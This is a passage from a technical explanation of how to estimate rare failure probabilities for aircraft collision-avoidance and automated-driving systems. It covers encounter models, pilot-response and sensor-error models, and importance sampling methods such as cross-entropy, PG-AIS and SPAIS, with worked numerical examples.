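The dynamic network then supplies vertical rates and turn rates for the next 50 seconds. While a vertical rate stays in the same range, the program redraws its exact value with a probability of about 5% per second, because redrawing it every second would make the aircraft's motion too jerky. The program simulates the two tracks separately, then shifts and rotates them so that the aircraft reach the chosen miss distances and angle 40 seconds after the start. The tracks continue for another 10 seconds in case an advisory delays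 the closest approach.

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared generated encounters with the radar data on features that the model does not explicitly contain. The two aircraft crossed in altitude in 12.46% of the radar encounters and 11.42% of 10,000 generated ones. Slow-closing encounters, in which the aircraft are already near each other 40 seconds before closest approach, made up 0.34% of the radar encounters and 0.56% of the generated ones. Both differences are more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although Kochenderfer and colleagues consider the results realistic. The model generates slow-closing encounters, which TCAS handles less well, about 65% too often.

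### Correlated and uncorrelated encounters

The Lincoln model just described is *correlated*. A controller has probably already warned at least one of the pilots, so the two tracks are statistically related, and the data must consist of pairs of tracks.

In an *uncorrelated* encounter, no controller has intervened and the aircraft meet by chance. The tester can draw the two tracks independently, so recordings of single aircraft are enough. Weinert, Harkleroad and colleagues (2013), in *Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, used four weeks of data from 229 radars, covering over 295,000 flight hours by aircraft under visual flight rules. They also used these aircraft to represent similar ones that carry no transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's identity and altitude to radar, because most radars give only a horizontal position for those aircraft, leaving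 no vertical rates to fit.

An unmanned aircraft may meet both kinds of traffic, and Weinert and colleagues say that a complete evaluation needs both kinds of model. Near airports it also needs a third because, as *Correlated Bayesian Model of Aircraft Encounters in the Terminal Area* (2022) explains, the earlier correlated model does not represent the standard routes for approach and departure. The new model comes in two versions, one fitted to data from airport radars and the other to data from a volunteer network of receivers. The radars detect aircraft with a wide range of transponders but cover a limited area. The network reaches some places the radars miss, such as the island of Martha's Vineyard, but detects only aircraft that broadcast their own position. Fitting both versions shows how much the results depend on the data source.

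### The European model

The European model, CREME, adapts the Lincoln design to over 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries, collected between 2015 and 2018. Dean and colleagues made several changes that matter for collision avoidance. They used an algorithm to remove the pilot's response wherever the data showed that an aircraft had received a TCAS advisory. The model also assigns aircraft to performance classes, so a light propeller aircraft cannot climb like a fighter. Vertical rates depend on the distance to the nearest standard flight level, because climbing aircraft tend to level off there.

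CREME also shows how expert judgement enters a model built from data. Its safety version uses only encounters with a horizontal miss distance of less than half a nautical mile, of which there are fewer than 24,000. Dean and colleagues reasoned that only luck had kept these aircraft from passing within 500 feet, so they reduced all the horizontal miss distances to less than 500 feet. This gives far more test cases for systems that tell pilots to climb or descend.

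The change largely cancels in a risk ratio, because it affects the runs with and without the avoidance system alike, but it does not cancel in an NMAC probability. If the misses were spread evenly over the half mile, only about one in six would lie within 500 feet, so the change would make the probability per encounter about six times too high. The team did not make this change in its version for drones, whose avoidance systems may also turn the aircraft left or right.

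### Aircraft with little data

Nobody can record the traffic of an aircraft that does not fly yet. Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation*, a catalogue of the Lincoln models and their relatives, shows how modellers cope when recordings are scarce:

| Aircraft | Basis of the model | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Gliders, balloons, ultralights and airships | GPS tracks posted online | over 96,000 tracks |
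| Hobby drones | flight logs uploaded by their owners | over 75,000 flights |
| Air-ambulance helicopters | flight recorders of one operator | 758 flight hours |
| Small commercial drones | maps of infrastructure that drones inspect | no flight data |

According to the catalogue, the air-ambulance model is unsuitable for other helicopters. The catalogue also lists a model of air-taxi flights, but has only question marks for encounters between air taxis and anything else. CREME includes large drones by giving them their own speed and climb limits and adding loitering patterns such as orbits and racetracks, but how often they manoeuvre is still based on piloted aircraft.

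A tester can also adapt an existing model to a new aircraft, but overwriting its variables one by one breaks the relationships between them. For example, slow aircraft usually fly low and meet other slow aircraft, so a tester who lowers only the speed will produce slow aircraft at airliner altitudes. One remedy that Kochenderfer and colleagues describe is to choose the new aircraft's speed first, then draw complete encounters from the original model and reject those with a different speed. This preserves the relationships, but in the worst case the number of rejected draws grows exponentially with the number of variables the tester fixes.

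### Whether the pilot follows the advisory

An encounter model describes flight before the avoidance system intervenes, so the simulation also needs a model of how the pilot responds to the intervention. If the tester samples the pilot's response from its nominal distribution, the response's probability cancels from the importance weight, but the failure probability still depends on that distribution.

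Londner and Moss (2018), in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, studied 80,955 radar-recorded encounters in which the first TCAS advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. By that measure, pilots responded 56% of the time.

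Compliance varied widely with the type of advisory and the situation. Pilots followed 77% of descend advisories and 44% of climb advisories, but only 29% of advisories that reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent. On approaches to parallel runways, they followed only 7% of these reversals, nearly all of which were instructions to climb instead of continuing down. The low rate is understandable, since the pilot can often see the other aircraft and would have to abandon a landing. Londner and Moss fitted a Bayesian network in which the response depends on five variables: whether the advisory reverses the vertical motion, whether it is a climb or descend advisory, whether the aircraft are approaching parallel runways, the horizontal distance between them, and the vertical rate.

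They then simulated nearly four million encounters from the Lincoln correlated model with two versions of the pilot. One had a 66% chance of responding in every encounter. The other followed the network, whose average response rate for these encounters was also 66%. The risk ratio was higher with the network than with the constant rate, by 21% when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11% when only one did.

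The average response rates were equal, but the network's pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where a response helped most. For example, suppose half of the encounters carry all the risk, and pilots respond in 42% of those and 90% of the rest. The average is still 66%, but pilots ignore 58% of the advisories in the risky encounters, instead of the 34% they would ignore if their response rate were the same in every encounter.

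Londner and Moss point out a weakness in their own comparison. Some of the low response rates came from recorded encounters in which pilots could probably see the intruder and safely ignore TCAS. The simulation applied the same rates to head-on encounters in which ignoring TCAS could mean a collision. The radar data do not show whether the pilots saw the intruder, so the network may exaggerate the danger. The comparison still shows that a correct average response rate does not guarantee a correct risk ratio.

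Drones need a different pilot model because the pilot is on the ground. *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2023) models the remote pilot's decisions, delays and strength of response.

### Other drivers and imperfect sensors

The nominal distribution for road vehicles is built in a similar way, using *naturalistic driving data*, recordings of ordinary people driving in ordinary traffic, instead of radar tracks. To model cut-ins, where another car moves into the lane ahead, the tester finds every cut-in in the recordings and notes the gap, the two speeds and the time taken. The tester then fits a joint distribution to these values and draws the starting conditions from it. A second model describes how the other driver accelerates and steers from then on, given the current gap and speeds.

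Modellers often fit smooth curves to such data instead of counting how many cut-ins fall in each range. The curve also assigns probabilities to cut-ins closer than any recorded. If the shortest recorded gap is three metres, the probability of a one-metre gap comes entirely from the shape of the curve. The recorded drivers were also reacting to other people, and they may behave differently around an automated truck that brakes earlier or leaves a larger gap.

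The disturbance can also be an error in the vehicle's perception. To fit a model of these errors, the tester compares the positions that the vehicle's software reports with more accurate ones, for instance from a better instrument or careful labelling afterwards. The errors usually persist, because a car hidden behind a van at one moment is probably still hidden a tenth of a second later.

### A requirement as an upper bound

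In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial truck. They started from a requirement that allows position accuracy to worsen with distance, rather than fitting a sensor model, because they say real sensor errors are skewed, expensive to measure and specific to the hardware.

The errors in the nearest vehicle's position follow normal distributions with mean zero. The standard deviations grow with the distance $x$ along the road and $y$ across it:

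$$\sigma_x = 0.02\,x + 1, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625\,y + 0.2$$

For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the typical error along the road is 2 metres. Warner and colleagues treat this distribution as an upper bound on the perception system's errors. They argue that a sensor that meets the requirement produces errors no larger than these, so the truck should be at least as safe with that sensor as in the simulation.

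The argument is valid under two conditions. First, each run with the real sensor can be paired with a run under the noise model in which the error at every step has the same direction and is at least as large. Second, a larger error never turns a collision into a safe run. Then, whenever the real sensor causes a collision, the paired run also ends in one, so the failure probability under the noise model is at least as high as the real one. If either condition fails, this is not guaranteed.

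A noisier sensor can make a failure less likely. Suppose the driving software ignores any reported position that is more than 2 metres off, because it looks implausible, and an error between 1 and 2 metres to the left causes a collision. Such an error occurs 13.6% of the time if the standard deviation is 1 metre, but only 7.6% of the time if it is 5 metres, because the software then ignores more of the errors.

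The direction of the errors also matters. In the cut-in that Warner and colleagues studied, a collision required errors biased to the left. Their noise model has no bias, and they score a sequence of errors by adding the log-probabilities of its steps, which treats the errors as independent once the distances are known. Unbiased, independent errors largely cancel out over time, so a real sensor with a small but constant error to the left could stay within the requirement at every step and still be more dangerous.

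The forty-step example shows how large this effect can be. With independent pushes of standard deviation 1, the failure probability was 3.17 in 100,000. If the standard deviation is halved but each encounter keeps the same push for all 40 steps, the sum of the pushes has a standard deviation of 20. It then reaches the failure threshold of 25.3 in about 10% of encounters, which makes failure over 3,000 times as likely even though the individual pushes are typically half as large.

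A requirement that limits only the size of each error is not enough to bound the failure probability. It would also have to limit bias and how long errors persist, and the tester would need evidence that larger errors do not make the software safer. A normal distribution can also underestimate how often very large errors occur. For example, a sensor can have the required standard deviation and still lose track of a vehicle far more often than the distribution would predict.

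### From encounters to flight hours

The models described so far generate encounters, so the simulation gives a failure probability per encounter. To get a rate per flight hour, the tester multiplies by the number of encounters per flight hour. If there are several types of encounter, each with its own model, their contributions add up:

$$\lambda_{\text{NMAC}} = \sum_k \lambda_k\, P(\text{NMAC} \mid \text{encounter of type } k)$$

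Here $\lambda_k$ is the rate of encounters of type $k$ per flight hour. Outside special-use airspace, Kochenderfer and colleagues counted 406,728 encounters in 18.2 million flight hours, or one every 45 hours. At 5 NMACs per 100,000 encounters, that would mean one NMAC in about 900,000 flight hours, compared with one in 1.2 million at the lower encounter rate that Espindle and colleagues used.

The encounter rate and the probability of an NMAC per encounter must use the same definition of an encounter. A looser definition adds harmless encounters, which raises the encounter rate and lowers the probability, so the product stays the same only if the tester changes both. The coarse radar search found over twelve times as many encounters as the final data set contains, so taking one factor from each would make the NMAC rate badly wrong.

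Encounter types that the models leave out add nothing to the sum. The Lincoln correlated model leaves out parallel approaches, flight below 1,000 feet and encounters between more than two aircraft, so the resulting rate includes only NMACs in the kinds of encounter it covers. The rate is also a national average, and Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that a study of one region or altitude may need its own encounter rate. EUROCONTROL's *CAFÉ evaluator* page lists four European models so far, including one for encounters between several aircraft.

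The conversion also works in reverse, giving the size of a simulation in flight hours. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* describes a comparison of ACAS Xa with TCAS on CREME encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. The radar data behind CREME cover 12 million flight hours. Simulating more encounters reduces the sampling error but adds no information about how aircraft behave.

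### Tails and dependence

An encounter model can match the averages in its data and still give the wrong probability for rare failures. The modelling choices that matter most are the probabilities of extreme values, the dependence between time steps, and the dependence between variables.

Data are scarcest for extreme values, the *tails* of a distribution. The Lincoln model has no vertical rates above 5,000 feet per minute, because the cleaning step removed them. In its fastest range, 3,000 to 5,000 feet per minute, it treats all values as equally likely, although 3,100 is surely more common than 4,900. CREME initially had too many encounters with excessive vertical rates, which Dean and colleagues corrected in response to Lincoln Laboratory's 2019 review.

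Adding one to every count can also matter more than it seems. In the highest altitude layer, the table for aircraft climbing at 2,000 to 3,000 feet per minute is based on 2,693 one-second transitions, none of which goes directly to a descent. Four of the nine ranges are descents, so after the additions they have a combined probability of 4 in 2,702. The added counts alone therefore cause such an aircraft to be commanded into a descent about once every 11 minutes of climbing. This hardly affects an average encounter, but a sudden reversal can defeat an avoidance system, so a proposal distribution designed to find failures will sample these reversals more often.

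Dependence between steps determines how long a climb or turn lasts. In the Lincoln model, each step depends only on the present second, and the model doesn't include the altitude to which a controller has cleared an aircraft. CREME's link to standard flight levels helps, but CREME still produces fewer level-offs than the real data contain, and level-offs cause a significant share of TCAS advisories. Radar data also limit how well any model can represent fast changes. Londner and Moss calculate that a standard TCAS manoeuvre can change the vertical rate by about 2,400 feet per minute in 5 seconds, roughly the interval between two sweeps of an airport radar.

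Dependence between variables includes dependence between the two aircraft. The Lincoln correlated model represents this in its first network, which sets the starting conditions and the miss distances. The second network has no arrows from one aircraft to the other, so after the start each aircraft changes its vertical rate and turn rate regardless of what the other is doing. If a controller tells one pilot to stop climbing and the other to stop descending at the same moment, the model can reproduce this only by coincidence. Dean and colleagues list the same lack of synchronisation among CREME's limitations and suspect it is one reason for the missing level-off advisories.

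## Choosing and fitting the proposal distribution

After settling the nominal distribution, the tester has to choose a proposal. Any proposal that covers all the possible failures gives the right answer on average, but some can need thousands of times as many runs as others. A proposal's *efficiency* is the number of plain Monte Carlo runs that give the same precision as one run from the proposal. If it is below one, plain Monte Carlo is the better choice.

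### Shifting the mean

The simplest proposal keeps the shape of the nominal distribution and moves its mean towards failure. In the 40-step example, an NMAC happens if the 40 random pushes add up to at least 25.3. Raising the mean push from 0 to 0.632 gave an efficiency of about 7,000.

The value 0.632 comes from the most likely failure. The nominal density of a run falls as the sum of its squared pushes rises, and the run that reaches 25.3 with the smallest sum of squares has 40 equal pushes of 0.632. So a search for the likeliest failing trajectory also tells the tester where to move the mean. The search need not be exact. *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* notes that approximate knowledge of the likeliest failure is often enough, because random sampling also covers the failures near it. In the example this holds up to a point:

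| Mean push | Runs that fail | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.316 | 2.3% | about 600 |
| 0.632 | 50% | about 7,000 |
| 0.949 | 98% | about 1,000 |
| 1.265 | 99.997% | about 3 |

Doubling the shift makes nearly every run fail but loses nearly all of the gain in efficiency, so a high share of failing runs does not show that a proposal is good. The pushes then add up to about 50.6 on average, whereas most failures under the nominal distribution only just reach the threshold of 25.3. A run at the threshold has a weight of 1, as in plain Monte Carlo, but the proposal produces sums that low in only about 3 of every 100,000 runs. Raising the mean push further, to 1.42, reduces the efficiency to about 1/30 of that of plain Monte Carlo.

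In a real system, the direction of failure is harder to find. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling, 2016) considers an aeroplane that follows a planned path past obstacles while gusts, control errors and measurement errors push it off course. The method uses a simplified linear model of the aircraft to find the most likely collision points. For each point, it computes the most likely change in the noise that would bring the aircraft there on average. The linear model only helps to choose the proposal, and the runs use the full simulator, so errors in the linear model reduce efficiency but cause no bias.

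### Why widening is dangerous

A tester who doesn't know where failures lie may prefer to make every disturbance more variable. Suppose the mean push stays at 0 and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5. NMACs then occur in 0.38% of runs, about 120 times as often as before, but the efficiency is only about 1/15.

The weight factor for one push $x$ is now $1.5\,e^{-0.278x^2}$. The mean square of a run's contribution, calculated as for the mean shift, is

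$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[w^2\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{fails}\}\big] = 1.203^{40}\,P(Z \ge 4.99) \approx 1{,}607 \times 3.04 \times 10^{-7} \approx 4.9 \times 10^{-4}$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. For plain Monte Carlo, the mean square is just the failure probability, 3.17 in 100,000, which is 15 times smaller.

Each step multiplies the mean square by 1.203, whether or not it helps to cause the failure. This hardly matters with a single step. The same widening would have an efficiency of 87 if failure meant one standard normal push above 4, which has the same probability. Over 40 steps the factor grows to 1,607, and over the 1,200 disturbance values of the F-16 problem it would be about $10^{96}$. Delecki and colleagues note more generally that the variance of an importance sampling estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions unless the proposal is well designed.

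A typical failing run from the widened proposal has large pushes in both directions, which real encounters lack, so its weight is only around one in a million. The average weight of a failing run is about 0.008, so nearly all of the estimate has to come from a few unusually calm runs. Even with the best standard deviation for this example, about 1.1, importance sampling is only a little over twice as efficient as plain Monte Carlo.

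### Mixtures

Failures often lie in several directions. If the intruder in the example can also cause an NMAC by descending, with pushes that add up to −25.3 or less, no single shift covers both cases. A *mixture* does. Before each run, the tester tosses a coin and uses a mean push of either 0.632 or −0.632 for all 40 steps. The weight divides the nominal density by the density of the whole mixture, whichever half produced the run:

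$$w(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,q_{\text{up}}(\tau) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q_{\text{down}}(\tau)}$$

With 1,000 runs the relative error is 6.7%, the same as for climbs alone. Dividing by the density of only the half of the mixture that produced the run would also give an unbiased estimate. In practice, though, the upward half would find only climbs and the downward half only descents, so the estimate would be about half the true value, as it is with the upward shift alone.

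A *defensive mixture* includes the nominal distribution itself. If a share $a$ of the runs comes from $p$ and the rest from $q$, then

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{a\,p(\tau) + (1-a)\,q(\tau)} \le \frac{1}{a}$$

because the denominator is at least $a\,p(\tau)$. With $a = 10\%$ no weight can exceed 10, and the efficiency cannot fall below about 1/10, however bad $q$ is. This is cheap insurance. Adding a 10% nominal share to the upward shift in the original example means that the tester needs only about 14% more runs.

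The tester must draw the mixture component once per run. Drawing it at every step caps each step's weight factor at 10, but these factors multiply, so the cap on the weight of a forty-step run is $10^{40}$.

Including a share of nominal runs limits how much a missed failure mode can inflate the variance, but it finds that mode no faster than plain Monte Carlo does. Suppose the tester has overlooked the descents and makes 50,000 runs, 10% of them nominal. Those 5,000 nominal runs contain, on average, 0.16 descents that end in an NMAC, so there is an 85% chance of seeing none. If one does occur, its weight is almost 10, and it adds 20 in 100,000 to the estimate, about three times the true total.

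Schmerling's aeroplane has a collision probability of about 0.4%, so nominal runs can still contribute. The proposal combines the nominal distribution with nine shifted components that overlap heavily. For example, the three most likely collisions are a wing strike at step 82, a stabiliser strike at step 83 and a wing strike at step 83, which are practically the same accident. The method therefore adjusts each component's share after every 20 runs to reduce the variance, while keeping the nominal share at 10% or more. Over 30 trials of 1,000 runs, the average standard error was 0.043 percentage points, compared with 0.209 for plain Monte Carlo. This makes the method about 24 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo for the same number of runs, but only about 12 times for the same computing time, because evaluating the densities roughly doubled the time per run.

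Fixed shares did almost as well on average, with a standard error of 0.048 percentage points. But in Schmerling's example, two collisions with large weights made the estimate jump. Half of the simulations were drawn from the nominal distribution, so no weight could exceed 2, but in a sample of 2,000, a single weight of 2 adds 0.1 percentage points to an estimate of 0.4%. Capping the weights prevents such jumps only if the cap is small compared with the failure probability times the number of simulations.

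### The cross-entropy method

So far the tester has chosen the shift by calculation. The *cross-entropy method* learns it from the simulator. The tester picks a family of proposals $q_\theta$, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean, and looks for the member closest to the failure distribution $q^*$. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(q^*/q_\theta)$ over trajectories from $q^*$. It is large if $q_\theta$ rarely produces trajectories that are common among real failures. Minimising it means maximising the average of $\ln q_\theta$ over real failures:

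$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q^*}\big[\ln q_\theta(\tau)\big] = \frac{1}{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\big[w(\tau)\,\mathbb{1}\{\tau \text{ fails}\}\,\ln q_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

On the right, $q$ is the tester's current proposal. The unknown $\mu$ is a constant factor, so it doesn't affect which $\theta$ is best.

If failures are very rare, the first sample contains none, and there is nothing to fit. The remedy is to start with an easier target. The tester needs a score $f(\tau)$ that measures how close a run came to failure, such as the smallest separation with its sign reversed, and a value $\gamma$ of the score at which failure begins. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, give the procedure:

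1. Draw a sample of runs from the current proposal, starting with the nominal distribution.
2. Rank the runs by score and keep those nearest to failure, usually the top 1% to 10%. The lowest score kept is the threshold for this round. If it is beyond $\gamma$, use $\gamma$ instead and keep all the failures.
3. Weight each kept run by its nominal density divided by its density under the current proposal, and refit the proposal to the weighted runs.
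4. If the threshold has not yet reached $\gamma$, go back to step 1 with the new proposal.
5. Draw a new, usually much larger sample from the final proposal and compute the importance sampling estimate.

The nominal density enters each refit through the weights in step 3. For a normal proposal with an adjustable mean, the refit is a weighted average. If $\bar{x}_i$ is the average push in run $i$, the new mean is

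$$m_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_{i \text{ kept}} w_i\,\bar{x}_i}{\sum_{i \text{ kept}} w_i}$$

In the forty-step example, with 10% of the runs kept and samples large enough to ignore chance, three rounds are enough:

| Round | Mean push sampled | Threshold for the sum | Mean push after refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.1 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.278 | 19.2 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.524 | 25.3 | 0.668 |

The final value is the average push among failures in real operation. Without the weights, the third refit would give 0.734, and every further round would raise it, because each proposal would be fitted to failures sampled from the previous proposal instead of failures in real operation.

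Kroese and colleagues demonstrate the method by estimating the probability that a project takes more than 20 time units. The project has ten activities with random durations, each averaging one unit. The threshold rises from 7.05 in the first round to 11.09, 14.69, 17.87 and then 20. A million runs from the last proposal give an estimate of 1.72 in a million, with an estimated relative error of 2%. A typical plain Monte Carlo sample of the same size gives 3 in a million, with an error of 60%.

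The method is less reliable with many variables. Kroese and colleagues also test it on 80 random inputs, each 0 or 1, where the true probability is $8.1 \times 10^{-28}$. A typical estimate was $3 \times 10^{-28}$, less than half the true value, and the stated relative error of 30% was too small to account for the gap. The weights used to refit the proposal are products over all the inputs, and a few large ones can dominate the fit. When they instead fitted the proposal to samples from the failure distribution, which needs no weights, the estimate was $7.96 \times 10^{-28}$.

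The family of proposals can also be too simple. If NMACs can come from both climbs and descents, the average push among failures is zero, so the best normal fit keeps a mean of 0 and raises the standard deviation to 1.19. Its efficiency is only about 2, compared with about 3,500 for the coin-toss mixture. With a finite sample, chance can also shift the fit towards climbs or descents, and the next round then draws most of its runs from that side.

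### Letting the proposal depend on the state

A fixed distribution for each push cannot adjust to the running total. Refitting its standard deviation barely helps, because the value only changes from 1 to 0.99. Adjusting to the total requires a proposal $q(x \mid s)$ that depends on the current state $s$.

The zero-variance proposal, which multiplies the nominal density of each disturbance by the probability $v(s')$ of failing from the next state, is of this kind. *Dynamic programming* computes $v$ backwards from the end. In the example, the state is the step number and the running total. After the last step, $v$ is 1 if the total is at least 25.3 and 0 otherwise. One step earlier, $v$ is the average of these values over the nominal distribution of the last push, and so on back to the start:

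$$v(s) = \int d(x \mid s)\,v(s')\,dx$$

This is quick with two state variables, but the full simulated encounter has twelve, and a grid with only ten values for each has a trillion cells. A rough approximation of $v$ is still useful if it is nonzero wherever failure is possible, because the importance weights correct for its errors.

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that learns $v$ while the simulation runs. After each step, the method moves its estimate of $v$ for the old state towards the new state's estimate times that step's weight factor. It then raises the probability of disturbances that lead to more dangerous states. A small positive floor on the proposal density keeps each step's weight factor bounded. In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 4 in 1,000, the method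 settled after about 550 runs, compared with 19,300 for plain Monte Carlo.

For larger problems, Xu and colleagues replace the table of values with a statistical model. They tested this version on a car turning left across traffic, with a collision probability of 1.7 in a million. After about 1,000 runs, 75% of the learned proposal's runs ended in a crash. The average estimate over five repetitions was 64% too high, with a standard deviation of 170% of the true value. This is the right order of magnitude from very few runs, but it is not precise. The estimate is also the learned $v$ itself, so unlike an importance sampling average, it is not guaranteed to be unbiased. The cross-entropy method produced crashes even more often but estimated a probability close to zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it had concentrated on some failure modes and missed the others.

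For systems driven by continuous random noise, $v$ solves a differential equation, which researchers have tried to solve with neural networks. Hult, Jain and colleagues (2024) report that one such method gives poor estimates for probabilities around one in 100 million, and they build on it with an adaptive learning method.

### Policy gradients

It is also possible to skip $v$ and fit a state-dependent proposal directly. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, do this with *policy gradient adaptive importance sampling*, or PG-AIS. A neural network takes the state and returns a distribution for the next disturbance. After each batch of 200 runs, the method changes the network's parameters $\theta$ a little in the direction

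$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\tau_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{\tau_i \text{ fails}\}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \ln q_\theta(x_{t,i} \mid s_{t,i})$$

This method does the cross-entropy refit in small steps and tightens the failure threshold in the same way. It also resembles the policy gradient method of reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to a reward. Here a failing run's reward is its importance weight, and a safe run's reward is zero.

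The test system was an inverted pendulum, which a controller tries to balance for 20 steps while random torques disturb it. It can fall to the left or to the right, and the failure probability is 1.96 in 100,000. Each method had 50,000 runs in each of ten trials. With one proposal, the average absolute error of PG-AIS was 51%, and the estimates were too low by the same amount. A method that finds only one of two equally likely ways to fall would give about this result. With a mixture of two proposals, each proposal specialised in one direction, and the error fell to 10%. For the cross-entropy method with fixed proposals, the error was 52% with one proposal and 25% with two.

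Corso and colleagues used an estimate from five million plain runs as the true value. Those runs would have produced about 98 failures, which gives the estimate a relative error of about 10%, so this test can't detect errors much smaller than that.

Adding the nominal distribution as a defensive component did not help, and with two proposals it raised the error from 10% to 21%. Corso and colleagues suggest that the nominal runs never failed and so added nothing to the estimate. PG-AIS also did not work in first experiments with many disturbances per step. Its update depends on a product of ratios, so the weight of a single run can dominate the update.

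### SPAIS

Delecki and colleagues designed *State-dependent Proposal Adaptive Importance Sampling* (SPAIS) to avoid these weighted updates. Like PG-AIS, it uses a neural network that maps the state to a normal distribution over disturbances. The network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and outputs both the mean and the covariance. But SPAIS fits the network to an unweighted set of trajectories, which it gradually turns into a sample of failures.

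It first replaces the yes-or-no failure indicator with a smooth curve:

$$P_\beta\big(f(\tau)-\gamma\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(\tau)-\gamma)/\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, the value in all the tests, a run exactly at the failure threshold scores 0.5. One that falls short by 0.05 scores 0.007, and one that falls short by 0.1 scores 0.00005. With the hard indicator all safe runs would score zero, and the algorithm could not tell a near miss from a harmless encounter. The smoothed weight of a run is

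$$\tilde{w}(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,P_\beta\big(f(\tau)-\gamma\big)}{q_\theta(\tau)}$$

The algorithm starts by training the network to imitate the nominal disturbance distribution and drawing an initial set of trajectories. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw one new trajectory $\tau'$ from the current proposal for every trajectory $\tau$ in the set. Store the new trajectory's score and ordinary importance weight for the final estimate.
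2. Replace $\tau$ by $\tau'$ with probability $\min\big(1,\ \tilde{w}(\tau')/\tilde{w}(\tau)\big)$. Otherwise keep $\tau$.
3. Adjust the network to make the disturbances in the updated set more likely, giving every trajectory equal weight.

The second step is the *Metropolis–Hastings* rule. The algorithm always accepts the new run if its smoothed weight is higher than the old run's. If the new weight is 30% of the old one, the algorithm accepts the new run with 30% probability. Repeating this with a fixed proposal would eventually make the set a sample from the smoothed failure distribution. The rule uses only the ratio of the two weights, so the unknown failure probability cancels.

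The nominal density therefore affects the fit only through the decision to accept or reject. Each trajectory counts once, so one with a very large weight cannot dominate the update as it can in PG-AIS. Such a trajectory can still slow progress, because the algorithm rejects nearly every replacement for it and keeps it in the set for many rounds.

At the end, SPAIS adds up the ordinary weights of all the runs that meet the real failure condition and divides by the total number of runs. The smoothing is used only in the fit, so it does not bias the estimate. The disadvantage of including the early runs is that they come from a proposal close to the nominal distribution, so a failure among them has a weight near 1. In the collision avoidance test, one such failure among 50,000 runs would add 2 in 100,000, or 90% of the true value, to the estimate. If the first 1,000 runs are close to nominal,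 such a failure occurs in about 2% of trials.

### The SPAIS tests

Delecki and colleagues compared SPAIS with plain Monte Carlo, PG-AIS and a cross-entropy method whose proposal does not depend on the state. The four test systems were an inverted pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, the forty-step aircraft encounter, and the F-16 ground collision avoidance system. Each method had 50,000 runs in each of ten trials. The last four columns give the mean absolute relative error:

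| System | Steps | Disturbances per step | Failures per 100,000 | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 1 | 1.96 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Crosswalk | 100 | 5 | 5.90 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Aircraft | 40 | 1 | 2.23 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| F-16 | 200 | 6 | 6.59 | 0.74 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.09 |

SPAIS had the smallest error on every system. On the aircraft encounter, plain Monte Carlo would need about 900,000 runs to reduce its average error to 0.18, so SPAIS has an efficiency of about 18. On the pendulum, the same calculation gives about 180. These figures count only simulation runs, so they exclude the time spent training the network.

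The learned proposals make physical sense. On the pendulum, SPAIS pushed in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning, so a single normal distribution per state covered falls to both sides. The cross-entropy proposal pushed in only one direction, and its estimates were 54% too low on average. In the aircraft encounter, SPAIS sent intruders from above and below equally, while the cross-entropy method favoured those from below. At the crosswalk, SPAIS made the pedestrian slow down in front of the car. On the F-16, it increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft was due to pull up, which delayed the recovery.

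An average over ten trials can vary considerably by chance. The theoretical average error of plain Monte Carlo is 0.46 on the crosswalk and 0.44 on the F-16, but its average over ten trials was below the theoretical value on one system and above it on the other. On the aircraft encounter, the errors of individual trials had a standard deviation of 0.21 for SPAIS and 0.43 for cross-entropy, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.15. The observed difference was only 0.08, so the trials do not establish that SPAIS is more accurate than cross-entropy on this system, although its advantage on the pendulum and the F-16 is clear.

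The reference values are uncertain by roughly 4 to 7%, because each system had only about 200 to 700 failures in ten million plain runs. The 6% error of SPAIS on the pendulum is about the same size as the uncertainty in the pendulum's reference value.

The comparison with PG-AIS may also be somewhat unfair. Its error of 0.47 on the pendulum is close to what Corso and colleagues found with one proposal, and well above the 0.10 they found with two on a pendulum with the same failure probability. On the aircraft and the F-16, PG-AIS underestimated the failure probability by 91% on average, whereas missing one of two equally likely failure modes would cause an underestimate of only 50%.

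### Surrogates for slow simulators

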